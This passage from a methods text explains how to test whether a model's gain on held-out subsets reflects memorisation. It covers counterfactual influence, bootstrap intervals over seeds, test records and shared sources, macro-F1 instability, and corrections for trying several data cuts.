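Most of these explanations are possible because the seen and strict groups contain different records. Counterfactual memorisation avoids this by comparing performance on the same record with and without that record in the training data. To measure reuse, one has to extend the comparison to performance on other records, and to leaving out whole sources rather than single records.

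Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the influence of a training record x on another record x′ as

infl(x ⇒ x′) = E[M(A(S), x′) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x′) | x ∉ S],

where S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is the model that training on S produces, and M is its performance on x′. If x′ is x itself, the influence is the counterfactual memorisation of x. The averages E are over random subsets and random training runs. The average is necessary because any one model either trained on x or did not. As *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) explains, the other outcome for that model is counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it.

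Zhang and colleagues measured how much training on one news article improved models' predictions on a held-out article, and found the strongest influence between near-copies. In one pair, the articles had the same text and differed only in the start of their web addresses. Training on one raised the share of words and word pieces that the models predicted correctly in the held-out one by 38 percentage points. For two differently worded reports of the same ice hockey game, the effect was 7 points.

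Leaving out one record at a time can miss reuse when several records carry the same information. In the invented legal example, a model trained without R1 can still learn the correction "fine up to 500" from R2. Zhang and colleagues saw this effect among about 38,000 articles with near-duplicates, where articles with more copies had lower memorisation scores (correlation −0.39). Measuring reuse of a law therefore requires leaving out every training record that cites it.

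Let G be the set of those records and t a test record under the same law. The benefit from having trained on the law is then

reuse(G, t) = E[M(A(S), t) | G ⊆ S] − E[M(A(S), t) | G ∩ S = ∅].

Researchers can calculate this for the method and for the baseline. The difference between the two is r, the part of the gain that comes from the component. An invented result for the same set of test records might be:

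| | Law in training | Law left out | Benefit from training on the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90 | 55 | 35 |
| Method | 90 | 65 | 25 |
| Gain | 0 | 10 | −10 |

The gain grows by 10 points when the law is left out. The records are the same in both columns, so neither the mix of classes nor the inherent difficulty of the records can explain this. The table also shows that the method benefits from familiar laws, though less than the baseline does.

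Leaving out each source in turn would take too many training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimate that doing this for each of 50,000 images would take millions of runs to reach a standard deviation below 0.1. They trained each model on a random 70% of the data instead. For any given record, some models have trained on it and others have not, so the same models can be used for every record. They used 2,000 models for the image collection ImageNet, while Zhang and colleagues used 400 language models for each of their datasets.

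Smaller experiments can need much less computing time, especially if the aim is an average over many test records. Suppose researchers repeated the legislative study 40 times, each time training on a random half of the laws. Each law would be in about 20 of the training sets and absent from the rest. At the speed Liu and Tan report for RoBERTa, running both the method and the baseline 40 times would take about 26 hours on one graphics card, or less because the training sets would be smaller. The results would come from the test records under familiar laws, which the strict subset excludes.

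The random halves also keep the amount of training data about equal in the two conditions. But models trained on half the laws are weaker than those trained on all of them, and may benefit more or less from any one law. The experiment cannot distinguish remembering a label from understanding what the law requires, since both come from training on the same records. It does not measure the effect of exposure during pretraining either, because that exposure is the same in both conditions.

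Feldman and Zhang's results complicate the answer, because memorised records can help with new ones. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by 2.6. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of a correct answer on a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points. In most pairs, the images looked alike.

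A method could do better on new laws partly because it memorised unusual training records that resemble the new ones. A gain on the strict subset shows that the method can succeed without the missing component, even if it relies on having memorised others.

### When the gain shrinks

A gain can also shrink for reasons other than memorisation. If the class that method D improves made up 40% of seen records and 10% of strict ones, its gain would fall from 10 points to 2.5. The strict records might be so hard that neither model can solve them. If the stricter partition involves new training, the training data may have changed in other ways.

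Pereira, Ransom and Mitchell (2026), in *When Are Predictions Enough?*, warn about this in their own results. They combined detectors of AI-generated images without retraining them, using either only the detectors' final predictions or their internal features, the numbers from which each detector computes its prediction. The gain is the AUROC of a simple feature-based combination minus that of the best prediction-based one, averaged over eight image generators.

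With six detectors of different designs, the gain was 0.105 on the ordinary split, where 66% of the test images also appeared in the data used to train the combinations or choose their settings. Pereira and colleagues then left out one generator at a time, training on images from the other seven and testing on images from the one left out. The gain fell to 0.081. The second design also used different training data and a different rule for choosing the baseline, so the fall may not be due to memorised images.

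| Rule for choosing the baseline | Gain, ordinary split | Gain, generator left out |
|---|---|---|
| Different rules, as in the main comparison | 0.105 | 0.081 |
| One best baseline for all generators | 0.105 | 0.111 |
| Best baseline for each generator | 0.091 | 0.081 |

When both sides use the same rule, the gain grows or shrinks slightly, depending on the rule. Pereira and colleagues therefore say that the comparison does not isolate the effect of overlap.

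They also removed the overlapping images from the ordinary training data. With a smaller set of baselines, the gain fell from 0.123 to −0.228. As a control, they removed the same number of real and fake images at random, and the gain was 0.149. Taken alone, these figures look like strong evidence that the feature-based combination had depended on memorised images.

However, the removal had also cut the real training images from 5,438 to 586 and left only one of their eight sources. The random control had the same number of images but kept the variety. For StarGAN, a generator with no identified overlap between its test images and the training data, the score of the feature-based combination still fell from 0.978 to 0.508, about chance level, but stayed above 0.96 with random removal. Removing memorised copies of StarGAN's test images is unlikely to explain this fall, because no such copies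 had been identified. The narrower range of training images is a more likely cause, and it may account for much of the fall on the other generators too.

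## How certain can a result on a small strict subset be?

The gain on a strict subset is an estimate from a limited number of training runs and test records. In the legislative study it comes from 18 runs but only 148 records, and the published intervals for the subset account only for uncertainty from the runs.

### Other runs and other records

A measured gain would change if researchers retrained the models with other seeds or tested them on other records of the same kind. They can estimate both kinds of variation with a resampling method called the bootstrap. For variation between runs, they draw 18 seeds at random from the original 18, with repeats allowed, and average their gains. They repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages gives a 95% interval. For variation between records, they keep the runs fixed and resample the test records in the same way, scoring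 both models on each draw.

An interval calculated only from differences between seeds doesn't measure how much the result would change with different test records, because all the runs use the same ones. If training involved no randomness, every run would give the same gain and the interval would have zero width, even with only ten test records. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right. Even if both models always repeat their answers, the second is not reliably better, because the number a model gets right would typically vary by about 5 from one set of 100 questions to another.

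Liu and Tan calculated both kinds of interval for the full test set of 696 records:

| Encoder | Mean gain in macro-F1 | 95% interval from resampling seeds | 95% interval from resampling records |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.92 | 0.51 to 1.35 | −0.41 to 2.25 |
| SAILER | 1.29 | 0.68 to 1.92 | 0.05 to 2.61 |

With RoBERTa, the interval from records is about three times as wide as the interval from seeds, and it includes zero. The registered rule used only the seeds because Liu and Tan's claim was that the method beats the baseline on average over training runs. The claim is well supported for these 696 records, but the gain is less certain to appear on another 696 rules, which is what a reviewer of new rules would want to know.

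The full-test intervals give a rough idea of how much the gain on the strict subset would vary if the subset contained other records. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, note that the width of an interval typically shrinks with the square root of the number of records. An interval for the 148 strict records should therefore be about √(696/148) ≈ 2.2 times as wide as one for the full test's 696. If the gain varies as much between strict records as between all test records, the interval is roughly 0.4 to 6.2 points for RoBERTa's gain of 3.28 and −0.2 to 5.4 points for SAILER's gain of 2.60.

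These rough intervals leave out the variation between runs. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, describe a bootstrap that resamples seeds and test records together. They used it to compare two ways of reducing gender bias in the language model BERT, with 25 training runs of each and a test built on 60 occupations. The p-value for the difference was 0.005 when they resampled only the runs, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations and 0.132 when they resampled both. A difference that looked firm across runs was therefore well within what chance could produce once the choice of occupations was also taken into account.

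### How the number of records sets the width

The effect of sample size is easiest to calculate for accuracy. For each test record, let d be 1 if only the method is right, −1 if only the baseline is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The gain is the average of d. If the models differ in correctness on 10% of records, d² is 1 on those records and 0 on the rest, so its average is 0.10. The variance of d is 0.10 minus the square of the gain, which is small enough to ignore. The standard error of the gain is then √(0.10/n) for n records, and the 95% interval extends

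1.96 × √(0.10/n)

on either side of the gain. The table also shows the result if the models differ on only 5% of records.

| Test records in the legislative study | Number | Half-width, 10% differ | Half-width, 5% differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test set | 696 | 2.3 points | 1.7 points |
| Tuple-new subset | 244 | 4.0 points | 2.8 points |
| Strict subset | 148 | 5.1 points | 3.6 points |
| Tuple-new with familiar laws | 96 | 6.3 points | 4.5 points |

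On 148 records, a gain of 3 points in accuracy is a net difference of four or five records. *Better than Average* (Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) discusses tests for paired scores, including the sign test, which ignores records on which the models tie. If the models differ on 15 records, the method must win at least 12 of them, a gain of at least 6.1 points, for the sign test to give a p-value below 0.05.

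The calculation compares the models record by record. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this because models tend to do well or badly on the same questions, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the difference between their scores. If we knew only that both models were about 85% accurate on 148 records, and treated the two scores as independent, the half-width would be 8.1 points instead of 5.1.

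Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ at the usual 5% level, one needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / δ²

records if the models differ on 10% of them. For a gain of 3 points this is about 870 records. With 148, the true gain would have to be about 7.3 points.

Averaging each model's results over many runs can narrow the interval, because some of the disagreements in a single run are due to chance. Wang found that for large language models, chance in the answers usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does, so averaging helps considerably. In the legislative study, however, the intervals from resampling records were still the wider ones after averaging over 18 runs.

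Intervals for small test sets also tend to be too narrow. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated many tests with a known true accuracy and counted how often the intervals contained it. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals for small test sets also contained it less often than they should.

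### Why macro-F1 is less stable

Macro-F1 gives each class the same weight, so a few records from a rare class can change it considerably. The strict subset contains only 12 sanction conflicts but 65 lawful rules. Suppose a model finds 9 of the 12 sanction conflicts and wrongly assigns three other records to that class, for an F1 of 75. Finding one more raises the class's F1 to 80, which raises macro-F1 by 1 point. If the model instead finds 62 of the 65 lawful rules, also with three wrong assignments, finding one more raises macro-F1 by only 0.16 points. These macro-F1 gains leave out the effect on the class to which the model had wrongly assigned the record. Either correction would raise accuracy by 0.7 points.

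A large test set does not help much if the class is rare. *ImageNet*'s standard validation set has 50,000 images but 1,000 categories, or about 50 per category. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) estimated that, for classifiers that recognise a single category, F1 on a sample of this size has a standard deviation of about 5.5 points.

André and colleagues tested confidence intervals on 12 medical image classification tasks, with 19 models per task. They fitted a distribution to each model's outputs, drew thousands of artificial test sets from it, and checked how often the intervals contained the true score. Scores averaged over classes needed more records for reliable intervals than scores that pool all the classes.

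Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for F1 were too narrow on small samples. They recommend a Bayesian interval instead, which starts by assuming that all possible shares of right and wrong answers are equally likely. This works for one model and two classes, where there are only four kinds of outcome. Comparing two models on five classes involves 125 combinations (5 × 5 × 5) of true label and two predicted labels. The same assumption would then carry as much weight as 125 imaginary records, one for each combination, compared with only 148 real ones, so the method would need a different starting assumption.

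### Records that share a source

All the intervals so far treat test records as independent. Records that cite the same law are not, because a model that misreads the law may get all of them wrong. They provide less information than the same number of records that cite different laws.

Miller adapts a standard correction from the social sciences. With one group c for each law, the standard error of the gain is

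SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c ( Σ_{i in c} (dᵢ − d̄) )² ),

where d̄ is the average of d. The deviations are added up within each law before squaring, so errors in the same direction reinforce each other. If every law has m records and the correlation between the values of d under one law is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For example, suppose the 148 records came from 37 laws with four records each. With ρ = 0.5 the factor would be 2.5, and the half-width would rise from 5.1 to 8.1 points. With ρ = 1 it would be 10.2 points, the same as for 37 independent records.

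The correction can be large. When Miller applied it to the scores of Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled. On RACE-H, which has 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages, the standard error grew by only 10%.

The bootstrap can account for shared sources by drawing whole laws instead of records. Each draw of a law adds all the test records that cite it, so a law drawn twice adds them twice. If some records cite several laws, the bootstrap should instead draw whole blocks of records connected by shared laws. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) asks a model each question in several wordings and similarly resamples each question with all its paraphrases.

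A strict subset can have a reasonable number of records but very few sources. Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, tested software agents that answer questions about business data. The benchmark generates tasks from families of templates and keeps each family in only one of its development, validation and test sets. As a result, the 80 test tasks came from 10 families, and all 16 ambiguous tasks, where the agent should ask what the user means, came from two families.

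Lee's agent, which combines a small language model with fixed rules, behaved correctly on a larger share of the test tasks than a larger model without the rules, by 23.7 percentage points. Resampling individual tasks gave an interval of 11.2 to 37.5 points for this difference, while resampling whole families of tasks gave −12.5 to 56.2. Lee warns that even ten families are too few for a reliable interval, and treats the second interval only as evidence that the first is too narrow.

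The ambiguous tasks come from only two families, so resampling families would be almost meaningless for these tasks alone. Each resample could contain only the first family twice, the second twice, or one of each. The interval would run from the score on one family to the score on the other, and no calculation could show what the score on a third would be.

### An interval for the growth of a gain

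"The gain grew on the strict subset" is a claim about the difference between two gains, so it needs an interval of its own. The natural comparison is between the strict subset and the seen records, which have no records in common. If the two groups are independent samples, the growth and its standard error are

D = gain on strict subset − gain on seen records

SE(D) = √( SE_strict² + SE_seen² ),

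and the 95% interval is D ± 1.96 × SE(D). For accuracy, with 148 strict and 548 seen records and models that differ on 10% of each, the half-width is 5.7 points.

A gain whose interval is above zero on the strict subset but includes zero on the seen records is not necessarily larger on the strict subset. Suppose the gain is 6 points on the strict subset, with an interval of 0.9 to 11.1, and 2 points on the seen records, with an interval of −0.6 to 4.6. The difference between the gains is 4 points, with an interval of −1.7 to 9.7, so the gain may be no larger on the strict subset.

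The same formula gives rough intervals for the growth in the legislative study. The seed-based intervals below combine Liu and Tan's Student-t intervals for the two groups. The record-based intervals are the full-test intervals scaled by sample size, as before.

| Encoder | Growth from seen to strict records | Rough interval from seeds | Rough interval from records |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 3.2 points | 1.4 to 5.0 | 0.0 to 6.5 |
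| SAILER | 1.7 points | −0.3 to 3.7 | −1.4 to 4.8 |

With RoBERTa, the growth is fairly clear across training runs but borderline across records. With SAILER, both intervals include zero. Accounting for both kinds of variation together, or for shared laws, would probably widen the intervals.

Another reason the seed-based figures are approximate is that the same 18 runs produced both gains, so a run's gain on one group may be correlated with its gain on the other. Anyone with the released predictions could avoid this problem by calculating the growth for each run and averaging the 18 results.

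Liu and Tan compare the strict subset with the full test set, which contains it. For accuracy, if q is the strict subset's share of the test set,

gain on strict subset − gain on full test set = (1 − q) × D.

Here q is 148/696, or 21%, so the comparison shows only 79% of the growth. If the strict subset made up 80% of the test set, it would show only 20%. The formula for independent samples is also wrong here, because the strict records are on both sides of the comparison. In the accuracy example, it gives a half-width of 5.6 points instead of the correct 4.5. Comparing strict with seen records avoids both problems.

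When each record cites one law and the cut is by law, shared laws cause no further difficulty, because all the test records under a law fall on the same side. A cut by law and revision can put records under the same law on both sides. The two gains are then no longer independent, so resampling should draw whole laws from the full test set and recalculate both gains each time.

### Choosing among several cuts

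Researchers can cut a test set by law, by law and revision, by document title or by town, and they must also choose how to handle normalisation and near-duplicates. If they try several options and report the most striking result, they are more likely to report growth that arose by chance. With five independent cuts and no true growth, the probability that at least one 95% interval excludes zero is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Real cuts overlap, which usually lowers this probability but leaves it above 5%.

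A simple correction for five cuts is to use a 99% interval for each, which keeps the total risk at 5% or less even if the cuts overlap. In the accuracy example, this increases the half-width for the growth from 5.7 to 7.5 points. The correction works only if researchers count every cut they tried, including those they did not report.

Liu and Tan added both cuts after seeing their main result and archived a record of the additions. This does not suggest they picked the cuts for their results, but readers cannot tell how many other cuts they might have reported if these had come out differently.

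If researchers registered a cut in advance, they would fix the component, key, comparison group, score and resampling method before anyone saw how those choices affected the gain. Because a cut depends only on the data, they can still count the subset's records, classes and source documents before registering it, without looking at any predictions, and drop a cut that leaves too few to detect a plausible gain.

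A registered analysis can still be wrong. Lee had registered an interval based on resampling tasks, which turned out to be too narrow because the tasks came from so few families. Lee kept the registered verdict, since registration is meant to prevent changes of method after the results are seen, but also reported the family-based interval. Lee concluded that the direction of the effect was better supported than its size.
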